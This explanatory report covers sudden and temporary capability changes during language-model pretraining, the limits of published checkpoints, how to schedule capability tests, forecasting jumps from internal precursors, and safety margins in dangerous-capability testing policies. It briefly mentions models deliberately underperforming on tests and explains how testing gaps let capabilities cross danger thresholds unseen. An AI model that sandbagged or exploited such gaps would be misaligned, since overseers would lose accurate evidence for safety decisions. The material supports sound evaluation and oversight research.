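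Induction heads formed in the same window. They work as a pair of attention heads in different layers. The first head adds to each token a record of the token before it. The second finds an earlier token whose record matches the current token, and copies that earlier token. If "Ms Okafor" appears in a text and "Ms" appears again later, the second head finds "Okafor", which was recorded as following "Ms", and makes the model more likely to predict "Okafor" next.

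Models with a single layer can't form this pair, and they did not go through the change. When Olsson and colleagues altered a network's design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the ability to use earlier text shifted to match. In small models with only attention layers, they also tested the link directly by switching heads off. For large models, their evidence was mostly that the heads and the ability appeared at the same time, so something else could have caused both.

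*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) found a similar change in BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words. Its loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000 in all three seeds. At the batch size used, those 10,000 steps covered about 1.3 billion tokens, or 1% of the planned run. First, some attention heads began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model's scores on the BLiMP grammar test started to rise sharply. Both changes also appeared under continuous metrics.

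To test whether the first change caused the second, Chen and colleagues penalised the model during training for attending to grammatically related words. The attention heads did not specialise, and grammar scores never rose sharply. A comparison of finished models would have missed this link, because among models trained from different seeds, those with more of this attention structure were no better at grammar. The penalty might have damaged other things the model needed, but applying it only for the first 3,000 steps slightly improved the model for a while.

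### Open checkpoints and the gaps between them

Both teams trained their own models, but most researchers rely on checkpoints that developers publish. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) notes that developers still rarely publish them for pretraining. The main exceptions are Pythia and the Allen Institute for AI's (Ai2's) OLMo models. Their training text is also available, so researchers can look up what text a model had been trained on by each checkpoint.

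The distance between published checkpoints limits what anyone can learn from them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives the spacing for OLMo3-7B and for Apertus-8B, another open model, and *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* describes a special release of early OLMo-2 checkpoints. The table shows how many checkpoints would fall within a change lasting 2.5 billion tokens, like the one Olsson and colleagues found.

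| Model | Billions of tokens between checkpoints | Checkpoints within the change |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, after step 1,000 | 2.1 | 1 or 2 |
| OLMo-2 1B, first 76 billion tokens | 2.1 | 1 or 2 |
| OLMo3-7B | about 4 | 0 or 1 |
| Apertus-8B | about 210 | almost always 0 |

The formation of induction heads would therefore appear as a single step in most of these records, and Apertus-8B's first checkpoint comes long after it. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with OLMo3 in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*. Pythia's use of word forms such as plurals and tenses began to improve before 100 million tokens, but OLMo3 has no published checkpoints that early.

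Researchers also leave many published checkpoints untested. Ai2 published 267 for one OLMo 2 model, and *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) tested 30 of them. The persona study tested 17 from OLMo3-7B, mostly from early in the run, where the researchers expected the most change. The largest gap between those 17, from 3.0 to 5.9 trillion tokens, contains about 700 published checkpoints.

Chang and colleagues planned in advance to increase the interval between checkpoints linearly, from 100 steps at the start to 25,000 at the end of a million-step run. At step t the interval is about 100 + 0.0249t, and integrating 1/(100 + 0.0249t) over the run gives ln(250)/0.0249, or about 222 checkpoints. The same number of evenly spaced checkpoints would have been about 4,500 steps apart, which is too infrequent to show most of the early learning. A schedule like this tests least often late in training,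 so it makes sense only if little happens then.

### Sudden reversals in OLMo3

Wen and colleagues found that a great deal can change between closely spaced checkpoints. They tested OLMo3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Apertus models with 8 and 70 billion. All four had trained on between 9 and 90 times as much text as a standard rule recommends for their size, so undertraining doesn't explain the results. They used only checkpoints from general pretraining, during which the text comes in random order.

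Each of their six tests has a tempting wrong answer or requires the model to connect scattered facts.

| Test | What the prompt contains | Tempting answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped | Examples with swapped labels, such as praise for a film marked "negative" | The usual label | The swapped label |
| Repetitive | Solved problems that all have the same answer, such as 83 | 83 again | The solution to the new problem |
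| Successive | Solved problems whose answers run 1, 2, 3 | The next number | The solution to the new problem |
| Truthy | Obvious true-or-false claims, then a surprising one | What sounds true | What is true |
| Intuitive | A trick question: a bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball | 10 cents for the ball | 5 cents |
| Persona | At least 90 harmless-looking facts about an unnamed historical figure | None | Further facts, such as the name of the person's doctor |

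Between 2.17 and 2.21 trillion tokens, OLMo3-32B's score on sums from the successive test fell from 81% to 0% and then recovered. Its scores on the other tests also swung. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, it named Hitler from the facts about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on the follow-up questions moved between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. There were only five follow-up questions, each asked 200 times, so a swing of this size means that the answers to about four questions changed.

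The smaller OLMo3 model's scores were often steadier because it kept failing. When asked to count letters after seeing examples that all had the same answer, it scored near 0% throughout pretraining. The larger model often got these questions right and then suddenly began getting them wrong. Greater size therefore raised scores on many tests but did not make them stable.

The reversals also affected what models learned from further training. Wen and colleagues trained successive checkpoints on code with security flaws, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Some checkpoints became more likely to choose harmful answers, and others slightly less likely. A safety researcher running this experiment could have reached opposite conclusions depending on which checkpoint they used.

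### Ruling out other explanations

The collapse on sums is too large to be due to chance in the choice of questions, because the test had 494 questions, which gives a standard error of 1.8 points at a score of 81%. Badly phrased answers can't explain it either, because Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities of fixed answers in every test except the persona one.

By contrast, accuracy stayed stable during pretraining on ten common datasets, including film reviews, mathematics word problems and general knowledge. The film reviews are the most useful comparison because they also appear in the flipped test. Wen and colleagues report scores between 80% and 100% with the normal labels across pretraining, so the model could evidently still tell praise from criticism at checkpoints where it ignored the swapped labels.

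The choice of metric could also have explained the swings, since a score can drop from perfect to zero when the probability of the correct answer falls from 51% to 49%. Wen and colleagues therefore plotted the probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one, and the swings remained. This rules out a tiny shift in probability as the cause, but a moderate shift would still be enough to make the score swing.

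Wen and colleagues also considered whether the training process was unstable. At high learning rates, a network's weights can bounce from side to side while the loss slowly falls, and a score might bounce with them. If so, one more training step should sometimes change the answers. To test this, they restored an OLMo3-32B checkpoint with its training state and ran one step on random pretraining text, using various batch sizes and learning rates. The probabilities hardly changed. But 20 billion tokens is thousands of steps at the usual batch sizes for large models, so the test doesn't rule out a drift that builds up over many steps.

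Merging five checkpoints tests the same idea over a longer stretch of training. If the weights were bouncing around a good central point, their average should lie near it and perform well. Merging reduced the swings but did not remove them, so bouncing may be part of the explanation but is unlikely to be all of it.

### Does the training text cause the reversals?

Wen and colleagues suggest that a way of answering that forms early and copies surface patterns competes for limited space in the network with another that works out the task. On this account, the text a model has read most recently determines which one dominates.

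Wen and colleagues tested whether pretraining text can control this behaviour by training an OLMo3-32B checkpoint further on three selections of it. One was random, one came from parts of the original run after which the model had tended to copy the pattern, and one came from parts after which it had tended to do the sums. The score kept swinging with the random text but held steady in the expected direction with the other two. This is good evidence that the text can control the behaviour, but it covers one test on one model, and Wen and colleagues call it preliminary.

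The result is also surprising because OLMo3's training text was in random order. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a stretch of 20 billion tokens contains 20 million of them. A topic that makes up 1% of all documents would then almost always make up between 0.995% and 1.005% of any such stretch. Since the mix of topics hardly varies, either a few particular documents matter a great deal or the model is so finely balanced that very small differences can change its behaviour.

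Chang and colleagues' experiment suggests another cause for some reversals. Their five runs used the same text in different orders, yet the loss on a given example often rose and fell at similar points in every run. For a typical example, the loss curve from one run was closer to that example's curve in another run than 99.93% of other examples' curves were. Reversals that recur across runs in this way can't depend on what a model had just read. They may come from the order in which it learns skills, as when a new rule temporarily overrides a correct exception. But the models were small, and Chang and colleagues compared smoothed curves, which would not show a collapse as brief as OLMo3-32B's.

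### How much the reversals matter for ordinary abilities

A test that compares two answers is unusually sensitive to changes in their relative odds. Suppose the odds of the correct answer against the tempting one vary from question to question by a factor of 2 per standard deviation. If the typical odds are 1.8 to 1 in favour of the correct answer, the model scores about 81%. If they shift to 7.4 to 1 in favour of the tempting one, it gets fewer than one question in 494 right. This 14-fold change in the odds also moves the difference between the two answers' probabilities from about +0.3 to −0.76.

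On an ordinary test, the correct answer may be 100 times as likely as any wrong one. The same 14-fold change would leave it only about 7 times as likely, but the typical answer would still be right. A shift of the same size inside the network could therefore wipe out one score and barely affect another. This would explain why the ordinary datasets looked stable, and it is a reason to check probabilities on them as well as accuracy.

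So OLMo3-32B may have changed only in how it responded when a pattern in the prompt conflicted with the task. Such conflicts occur in practice, for example when a user pastes in several examples that happen to share an answer. The flipped test is further from normal use, since a person might want a model to keep calling praise positive even when the examples label it negative. A low score on that test shows a change in behaviour, but not clearly a loss of ability.

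Wen and colleagues also compared datasets within each test and found that a checkpoint that did badly on one often did well on another. In the flipped test, scores on two collections of film reviews correlated at 0.43, while scores on reviews and on topic questions were almost uncorrelated. Scores on paraphrased versions of the same reviews moved closely together. An average over eight datasets with pairwise correlations of 0.1 would be 46% as volatile as the score on a single dataset, so even an average of these sensitive tests would hide much of the movement.

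Nishida and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect on ordinary benchmarks. Over the last fifth of training, the standard deviation of their 13-billion-parameter model's score across checkpoints was 2.9 points on multiple-choice questions, 2.5 on identifying names in text and 0.5 on mathematics, but only 0.6 for the overall score. Their figures imply that an equally weighted average of the eight unstable categories would vary by 0.7 points if the categories fluctuated independently. The overall score varied by about that much, so the categories seem to fluctuate mostly independently. These results don't contradict the stable curves that Wen and colleagues report, since changes of 2 or 3 points would be hard to see next to a fall of 81.

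### Choosing a checkpoint for further training

Reversals could matter to a developer even if they don't show in ordinary scores, because post-training starts from a single checkpoint. Wen and colleagues picked two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well across their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly. They trained both on worked mathematics solutions, then tested them on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% and the later one 29.8%.

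The earlier checkpoint also beat the others tested, including the final checkpoints from pretraining and from the stage after it. Later checkpoints did better on mathematics, the subject of the training, so a developer who judged by mathematics performance would probably have chosen one of those.

Guessing gives 25% on GPQA, so the gap is large compared with how far either model scored above chance. But GPQA has few questions. The gap is 2.1 standard errors if Wen and colleagues ran the main set of 448 questions once, and 1.4 if they ran the best-known subset of 198 once. Giving both models the same questions should reduce this error, while variation between repeated training runs would add to it. Wen and colleagues chose the two checkpoints for their results on other tests, before looking at GPQA, which makes it less likely that the gap is a product of selection.

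The safety result is harder to attribute to chance. After general post-training, both checkpoints were tested against attacks in which someone writes the opening of a harmful answer and leaves the model to continue. The earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of the time and the later one 21%. Even if the test used only 100 attacks, that difference would be five standard errors. But the result compares only two checkpoints. Wen and colleagues also could not extend the mathematics result to reinforcement learning, because the model's written reasoning quickly shrank when they tried.

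Earlier evidence suggests that more pretraining can make a model a worse starting point for fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that OLMo-1B did over 2% worse on several benchmarks after instruction tuning when it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to a lasting effect of long training, so the result supports the general point about choosing checkpoints but is not evidence of sudden reversals.

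A search in early December 2026 found no independent replication of the OLMo3 result and no published reply. The closest thing to a replication is the study's own report of similar swings in Apertus, a model from a different developer. However, Apertus has just over 40 intermediate checkpoints, and they are far apart. If an Apertus-8B score collapses at one checkpoint and is normal at the checkpoints on either side, the collapse could have lasted for almost 420 billion tokens or for very few. The Apertus swings are therefore evidence that scores reverse, but not that they reverse as fast as in OLMo3-32B.

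### Gradual and mixed learning

Many abilities show no abrupt jumps. *How2Everything* (2026) tested OLMo-2 7B on writing instructions for everyday tasks, using eight checkpoints from pretraining and one taken after each later training stage.

| Training so far | Score |
|---|---|
| 9,000 steps | 0.09 |
| 46,000 steps | 2.61 |
| 93,000 steps | 4.74 |
| 187,000 steps | 7.10 |
| 371,000 steps | 7.66 |
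| 557,000 steps | 8.39 |
| 743,000 steps | 8.84 |
| 928,646 steps (end of pretraining) | 10.43 |
| End of mid-training | 22.29 |
| End of post-training | 27.36 |

The score rose throughout pretraining, quickly at first and then slowly. It more than doubled during mid-training, a shorter stage in which Ai2 uses more focused text and lowers the learning rate to zero. Nobody tested a checkpoint within that stage, so the gain could have been sudden or steady. The slow rise during pretraining does not prove that learning was smooth either, because the later tests are about 186,000 steps apart and the score could have collapsed and recovered between them.

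Learning can also look sudden or gradual depending on the scale of the horizontal axis. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues describe three phases in how Pythia learned word forms: a flat start, a period of fast improvement and a plateau. The fast period runs from about 100 million tokens to somewhere between 1 and 10 billion. On their logarithmic axis, this period is a long slope that covers a 10- to 100-fold increase in training text. On a linear axis, it would take up at most the first 3% of the run and look like a jump.

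In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) used two statistical methods, rather than judging curves by eye, to date changes in how a small language model handled grammar. They trained the model on 100 million words and tested its checkpoints on all 67 categories of BLiMP. For each category, they tracked the gap in perplexity between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a continuous measure of which kind was more probable under the model.

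In 34 categories the model preferred the correct sentences both early and late in training, and in 9 it went from wrong to right. In the other 24 it was wrong both early and late, though some of those contain odd or ambiguous sentences. No category went from right to wrong. This is evidence against lasting losses of ability, but it can't exclude short ones, because each early or late figure averages 30% of the checkpoints.

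The two dating methods often disagreed. For the nine categories that the model learned late, the first put the change at step 20,367 on average and the second at step 6,994, in a run of 30,800 steps. The first method compares the average gap before and after every possible date and picks the date with the largest difference. This works well for a single clean jump, but not for steady learning. If the gap grows evenly from 0 to 10, splitting the run a quarter of the way through gives averages of 1.25 and 6.25, and splitting it halfway gives 2.5 and 7.5. The difference is 5 at every date, so the method has no basis for choosing one.

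Noise then determines which date is chosen, and dates near the start or end of the run are more likely to be chosen because one of the two averages there is based on very few checkpoints. With 40 checkpoints, the difference between the averages is more than twice as noisy after the second checkpoint as in the middle. This may be why the method dated several categories to step 350 and others to step 30,000. The second method gave only five different dates for the 43 categories that the model got right. Change-point analysis always needs a check that an abrupt change occurred, since either method can return a date for a curve that rises gradually.

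Separate skills within one task can also develop at different speeds. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained small networks on lists of equations such as "ab = c". The letters stood for something different in every list, so the networks had to work out the rules from the other equations. In repeated runs, they learned the skills in the same order: first where the punctuation goes and which letters belong together, then how to copy an answer from earlier in the list. The loss dropped sharply when they learned to copy.

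Two later skills improved gradually and together. One was ruling out answers that other equations had already used. The other was recognising an identity element, a letter that leaves others unchanged, as 1 does in multiplication. The networks learned this second skill in two parts. They first favoured both letters in the question, which gave the right answer about half the time, and reached nearly 100% only after learning to reject the identity element. A test at a single checkpoint in between would have found a score of about 50% and could not have shown that the network had learned half of the method.

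The same study shows how loosely researchers use words like "abrupt". Todd and colleagues describe a sudden rise in accuracy on questions that copying can't solve, yet the two skills they call gradual are enough to solve 68% of those questions. Both descriptions may be fair for the graphs they refer to, but they can't be compared unless the width of each change and the interval between tests are stated.

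In later work on induction heads, *Beyond Induction Heads* trained networks on a harder version of the copying task, in which they had to infer from examples what to do. The networks went through several phases, each with its own mechanism, instead of the single change seen with the original task. In full-scale pretraining, *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* found that most of the internal features it tracked began to form around the same point in training, while more complex ones formed later. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* reports that a model can fit its training text well before it improves on new text of the same kind, and that this delayed improvement comes at different times for different groups of data.

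## Testing schedules and early warnings that could catch jumps

Testing every saved checkpoint on many separate skills would reveal most of the changes that averaged scores and long gaps between tests hide, but few developers can afford to do this. The rest have to choose when to test during the training run. The best choice depends on whether they want to find lasting jumps or temporary ones, and on when those jumps are likely to happen.

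### Spreading a fixed number of tests

Suppose a run covers 1,280 billion tokens and the developer can pay for 16 full tests. Even spacing puts the tests 80 billion tokens apart. If the gaps widen instead, the first test might come at 5 billion tokens, with each later gap 10 billion tokens longer than the one before. The last gap is then 155 billion tokens, and the sixteenth test falls at the end of the run.

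A schedule with widening gaps between tests is better for locating changes that come early. Olsson and colleagues found that the ability to use earlier text appeared between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The widening schedule would place that change in the first 5 billion tokens, while the even schedule could only place it in the first 80 billion. But Madaan and colleagues saw MMLU scores jump at around 800 billion tokens, where the widening schedule has a gap of 125 billion tokens, compared with 80 billion for the even schedule.

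Evenly spaced tests are better at catching temporary changes that could come at any time. If a dip lasts 40 billion tokens and is equally likely to start anywhere in the run, the even schedule has a 50% chance of catching it and the widening schedule has a 44% chance. The widening schedule does worse because some of its early tests are less than 40 billion tokens apart, so two of them can land in the same dip.

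### Halving the interval

Suppose the developer saves a checkpoint every 10 billion tokens, which divides the run into 128 intervals. If the model lacks a skill at the start, gains it during the run and never loses it, the binary search that Baherwani and colleagues used on Pythia can find the interval containing the jump. Each test halves the range, so seven tests are enough (2⁷ = 128).

For example, if the jump came between checkpoints 85 and 86, the developer would test checkpoints 64, 96, 80, 88, 84, 86 and 85, in that order. The model would fail at 64, 80, 84 and 85 and pass at 86, 88 and 96, which leaves only the interval from 85 to 86.

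Repeatedly halving the search range fails when the change is temporary. If a model scores 81% at both ends of the run and 0% at checkpoints 85 to 88, the developer sees no change to search for. A test at checkpoint 64 would also give 81%, so it would not show which half to search next. To be sure of finding a collapse that lasts for four checkpoints, the developer must test every fourth checkpoint, which takes 31 tests. Finding one that lasts for a single checkpoint could take 127.

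A single wrong result from sampling noise can also send the search into the wrong half. With 50 questions per test and a jump from 45% to 55%, each test has about a 24% chance of falling on the wrong side of 50%, so all seven tests would be right only about 15% of the time.

A mixed plan uses eight tests at intervals of 160 billion tokens, then repeatedly halves any interval in which the score changed. Four more tests narrow the location of a jump to within 10 billion tokens, so the budget of 16 tests covers two jumps. However, the developer still learns of each jump only at the next scheduled test.

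### Cheap tests that trigger full ones

Another option is to run a quick test often and a full test only when the quick one changes. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the quick tests leading indicators. They can be ordinary benchmarks or perplexity on scientific and technical text. Some developers have begun to build dashboards that show these measures during training, though this is not yet established practice.

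Suppose a quick test uses a twentieth of the compute of a full one. Running it at all 128 checkpoints uses as much compute as 6.4 full tests, which leaves enough for nine full tests.

| Plan for a budget of 16 full tests | Precision in dating a lasting jump, in billions of tokens | Chance of catching a dip of 40 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | 80 | 50% |
| Widening spacing | 5 to 155 | 44% |
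| Eight even tests, then halving | 10, for up to two jumps | about 25% |
| Quick test at every checkpoint, with up to nine full tests | 10, if the quick test responds | close to 100%, if the quick test responds clearly |

The developer also has to choose how large a change should trigger a full test. If the quick test has 200 questions, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 5 points at 50% accuracy. A 10-point trigger would produce about six false alarms in the run, which would use up most of the nine full tests. A 15-point trigger would produce one false alarm about every three runs, but it would miss half of real 15-point changes.

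The plan works only if the quick test responds to the skill that changes. When OLMo3-32B stopped doing sums after misleading examples, its scores on ten common datasets held steady, so a trigger based on those datasets would have missed the collapse. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably predict what a given benchmark gain means for real-world abilities. It also recommends further testing after an unexpectedly low score, which may point to a faulty test or a model that is deliberately underperforming. This rule is also useful for finding transients, because a trigger that responds only to gains would miss every collapse.

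### Forecasting a jump from inside the network

Scheduled tests detect a jump after it has happened. Howe tried to forecast one from a precursor, a measurable internal change that comes before a capability appears. The experiment used 30 small two-layer language models with identical settings but different seeds. The models learned an artificial language in which some sequences repeated, and the capability to be forecast was continuing a repeated sequence.

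Howe counted the skill as learned once repetition lowered the loss by at least 2 nats (natural-log units), which makes the correct token about 7.4 times as probable. The precursor was an attention head that records the previous token, because induction heads need such a head to copy. The alarm went off when any first-layer head scored 0.10 on a measure of how strongly it attended to the previous token.

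The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the skill appeared, or about 15% of the training time up to that point. An alarm based on training loss gave a median warning of 50 steps, even though Howe chose its threshold with hindsight to give the best result. In at least one run, it came 25 steps too late.

Both alarms ranked the runs by arrival time equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.977. An alarm that goes off just as the skill arrives can rank the runs almost perfectly and still be useless as a warning, so a forecasting study needs to report the warning time as well as the correlation. The small early improvements in copying were almost uncorrelated with when the skill arrived (−0.03).

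### How precise the forecasts were

Howe used 15 of the runs to measure how much the warning time varied, then used that variation to turn each alarm into a range of dates. The ranges were typically 300 steps wide and were meant to contain the true date about 90% of the time. They did so in all 15 remaining runs. A method with a true success rate of 90% would do that about one time in five, so the result is consistent with that target but can't confirm it precisely.

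The forecasts are less impressive when compared with a simple guess. All 30 models learned the skill between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so someone who had seen a few earlier runs could have guessed a range of about 1,750 steps without looking inside the network. The precursor narrowed that range by a factor of nearly six.

Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tested it on new settings. It gave correct ranges for all ten runs of a wider model with less repetition, and for nine of ten runs in a different artificial language. The rule would have failed if the pace of training had changed, because halving the learning rate made the warning time 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes per step, made it 2.35 times as long.

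A proportional rule worked across these settings. In 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the skill's arrival, so Howe forecast that the skill would arrive at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm. This was correct in all five runs at a new learning rate. But the range is much wider than before: for an alarm at step 5,500, it spans 1,375 steps, from 6,105 to 7,480, which is not much better than the simple guess for the original settings. The proportional rule is mainly useful when a developer changes the settings and has no comparable runs.

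### Blocked runs and the trap language

A warning system also needs tests on models that never gain the skill, since an alarm that always goes off would also catch every jump. Howe trained 15 such models. Ten trained on text with no repetition, so training did not reward copying. The other five had only one layer, too few for induction heads. The alarm did not go off for any of the 15.

The first ten were easy cases because, in the original language, the next token depended only on the current one unless a sequence was repeating. A model that saw no repetition gained nothing from attending to the previous token. Howe designed a trap language in which the token before the current one also helped to predict the next, so models had a reason to develop the precursor whether or not they could learn to copy. The simple alarm went off in all ten blocked runs in this language.

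Howe fixed this by raising an alarm only when the precursor and the first signs of copying appeared at the same test. This combined alarm gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs that learned to copy, it gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. Neither signal was reliable alone, because the first signs of copying also set off temporary false alarms in two of those ten runs.

Across all the experiments, the properly designed alarm did not go off in any of the 33 blocked runs. Even if those runs are representative, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9%, using a 95% limit. An earlier set of experiments, on networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits, showed that an alarm tuned to avoid false alarms can fail when the training method changes. The best alarm gave 10,400 steps of warning in ordinary runs, but lost that warning time when Howe held the overall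 size of the weights at levels where ordinary networks never generalised. A simpler measure still worked but was more prone to false alarms.

### From small models to large ones

Public checkpoints can't be used to properly test this kind of forecast. Howe examined five Pythia runs with 70 to 410 million parameters. At 1.07 billion tokens, the precursor was already about ten times its starting level, but repetition lowered the loss by only 0.022 nats. By the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, the reduction was 9.7 nats. The whole transition fell between the same two checkpoints in all five runs, so the data show that the precursor came first but not how much warning it gave in each run.

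The precursor also appeared before copying in two generations of OLMo models. An OLMo-2 checkpoint at 1 billion tokens had the precursor but couldn't yet copy, and the next one that Howe tested, at 21 billion tokens, could. The smallest Pythia model later lost much of its induction ability, so a warning that a skill is arriving doesn't show whether the skill will last.

Precursors are hard to use in leading models mainly because researchers have to know how a skill works before they can look for its precursor. They understand induction heads unusually well, but nobody has a similar account of how a model learns to plan a cyberattack, a skill that may depend on many mechanisms. A method such as POLCA might suggest where to look, but it needs very frequent checkpoints.

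A developer would also need several runs to calibrate the forecast and some blocked runs to measure false alarms. Howe argues that a developer could in principle block a skill at any scale by removing the training text that teaches it. These extra runs would be very expensive for a leading model, which a company usually trains only once. The developer could use smaller models instead, but the forecast would then have to transfer across model sizes as well as settings.

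### What prompts a safety test

Safety decisions depend most on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, a level of capability at which its developer thinks it needs stronger safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all specify dangerous capabilities in advance in their published frameworks. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

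Anthropic has changed its approach to testing intervals and safety margins. The first version of its policy, from 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with improvements in training efficiency. The policy also required a buffer of at least a factor of six between a model's effective compute and the danger threshold. A model's effective compute could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold.

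That buffer had to cover testing time, weak tests and any jump in capability. It also assumed that testers could predict how much more compute a model needed to become dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The buffer would therefore be less reliable if capabilities jumped.

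Anthropic then dropped the sixfold buffer and extended the time limit from three months to six. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026 and has no fixed compute trigger or numerical buffer. Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. It requires a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis of a single model in two situations:

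- when Anthropic publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed
- within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those models, either from automated research or from misaligned behaviour where the stakes are high

These rules govern published analyses, and Anthropic may test more often. But under the second rule, the 30 days start when the company reaches a judgement, which may be later than the change in the model's capability. A scheduled report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If an internal model jumped just after one report's cut-off date and nobody noticed, the next scheduled report to cover the jump might not appear for seven months.

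Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment of misaligned models that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale. For automated research, the policy allows the company to act before a test shows that a model has crossed the threshold. The threshold is an observed or expected doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automation. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a company filing of 10 November stating that Anthropic had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it.

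Acting on expectations provides a margin without a buffer, but it depends on judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR published this view nearly four months after the date it was assessing.

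### A model of dangerous-capability testing

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how late testers might be in detecting a dangerous capability. The model places danger on a single scale. Testers can't see a system's true level, yₜ, and instead report the highest level at which any test detects danger. In the model, tests can miss a danger but never give a false alarm, so the reported level is never above the true one.

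The tests have a sensitivity r(y) at each level y of the scale. The probability that the testers report a level no higher than y is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to yₜ

If the sensitivity is a constant k, the chance that the report is at least d levels too low is e^(−kd). The average underestimate is about 1/k once the true level is well above zero. With k = 2, the report is half a level too low on average and at least 1.5 levels too low about 5% of the time.

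In Bova and colleagues' examples, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the danger threshold is 5, and the true level rises by 1 per time step. Their results imply sensitivities of about 2 for good tests and 0.5 for weak ones. In two examples, sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6 because nobody has built tests for more severe dangers.

| Sensitivity of the tests | Average delay when they detect the crossing | Chance of missing it completely |
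|---|---|---|
| 2 at every level | 0.5 steps | below 0.01% |
| 0.5 at every level | 1.5 steps | 8% |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | just under 0.5 steps | 9% |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 1.27 steps | 41% |

The average delay can be misleading on its own. It is shorter in the last row than in the second, but only because it leaves out the 41% of cases in which the testers never detect the crossing.

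In this model, a big jump is easier to detect than a small one. With a sensitivity of 0.5 throughout, testers have a 39% chance of noticing that a system at level 6 has crossed the threshold, and a 78% chance if it jumps straight to level 8. But by the time they notice the larger jump, the system is already three levels past the threshold, so they need a margin as well as a good test.

The results also show why the choice of levels to test matters. A jump can carry a system past everything testers measure if they concentrate on dangers just above its current level, but if they test only at the threshold, they can't see the system approaching it. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the testing budget between the two, and warn that infrequent sampling can lead to sudden surprises.

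The model leaves out temporary jumps because it assumes that once a test has detected a danger, the result stays valid for later systems, so the reported level can never fall. Bova and colleagues also say that the sensitivity of real tests is hard to work out, so the model's numbers illustrate relationships rather than estimate actual risk.

### How large a margin needs to be

Their formula can be extended to calculate a safety margin. Suppose danger normally rises by g levels a month, tests are h months apart, and it takes d months to finish a test and act on the result. Suppose also that at most one jump of size J can occur before the developer acts on the next test. To have a 95% chance of responding before the system crosses the threshold, the developer needs a margin of

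M = g(h + d) + J + ln(20)/k

The first term covers ordinary growth, the second covers the jump, and the third covers underestimates by the test, which are larger than this term only 5% of the time. With g = 0.2, half a month to respond and k = 2, the third term is 1.5 levels and the margins are as follows.

| Months between tests | No jump | Jump of 1 level | Jump of 2 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
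| 3 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 |

If the threshold is level 5, tests are three months apart and the largest plausible jump is one level, the developer should start strengthening safeguards when a test result reaches level 1.8. With six months between tests and a possible jump of two levels, the developer would have to start at level 0.2, which is almost from the start.

Testing more often reduces only the first term. Even with continuous testing and an instant response, a one-level jump would need a margin of 2.5 levels. With frequent tests, a developer learns sooner that a jump has happened, but the tests can't stop the jump from crossing the threshold. J is hard to choose because past tests at long intervals may not show how large a sudden jump can be.

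### Better tests or more frequent ones

More frequent testing can make each test worse. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline because its teams wanted to improve their elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Some of those tests still lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. The company then lengthened the interval between rounds to six months, partly to avoid rushed work.

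The margin formula shows when this trade is worthwhile. In the example above, testing every six months instead of every three adds 0.6 levels to the margin. If the extra time raises the tests' sensitivity from 2 to 4, the allowance for underestimates falls by 0.75 levels, so the margin the developer needs shrinks by 0.15 levels. If the sensitivity rises only to 3, the allowance falls by 0.5 levels, so the margin grows by 0.1 levels and the longer interval is not worthwhile.

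Weak elicitation can also create a false jump. If a model solves a task on 10% of attempts, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. A tester who moves from one attempt to ten, and can tell which answer is right, would see the score rise from 10% to 65% with no change in the model. Tests in the middle of training are especially likely to underestimate a model's abilities, because it may not yet follow instructions well enough to demonstrate them.

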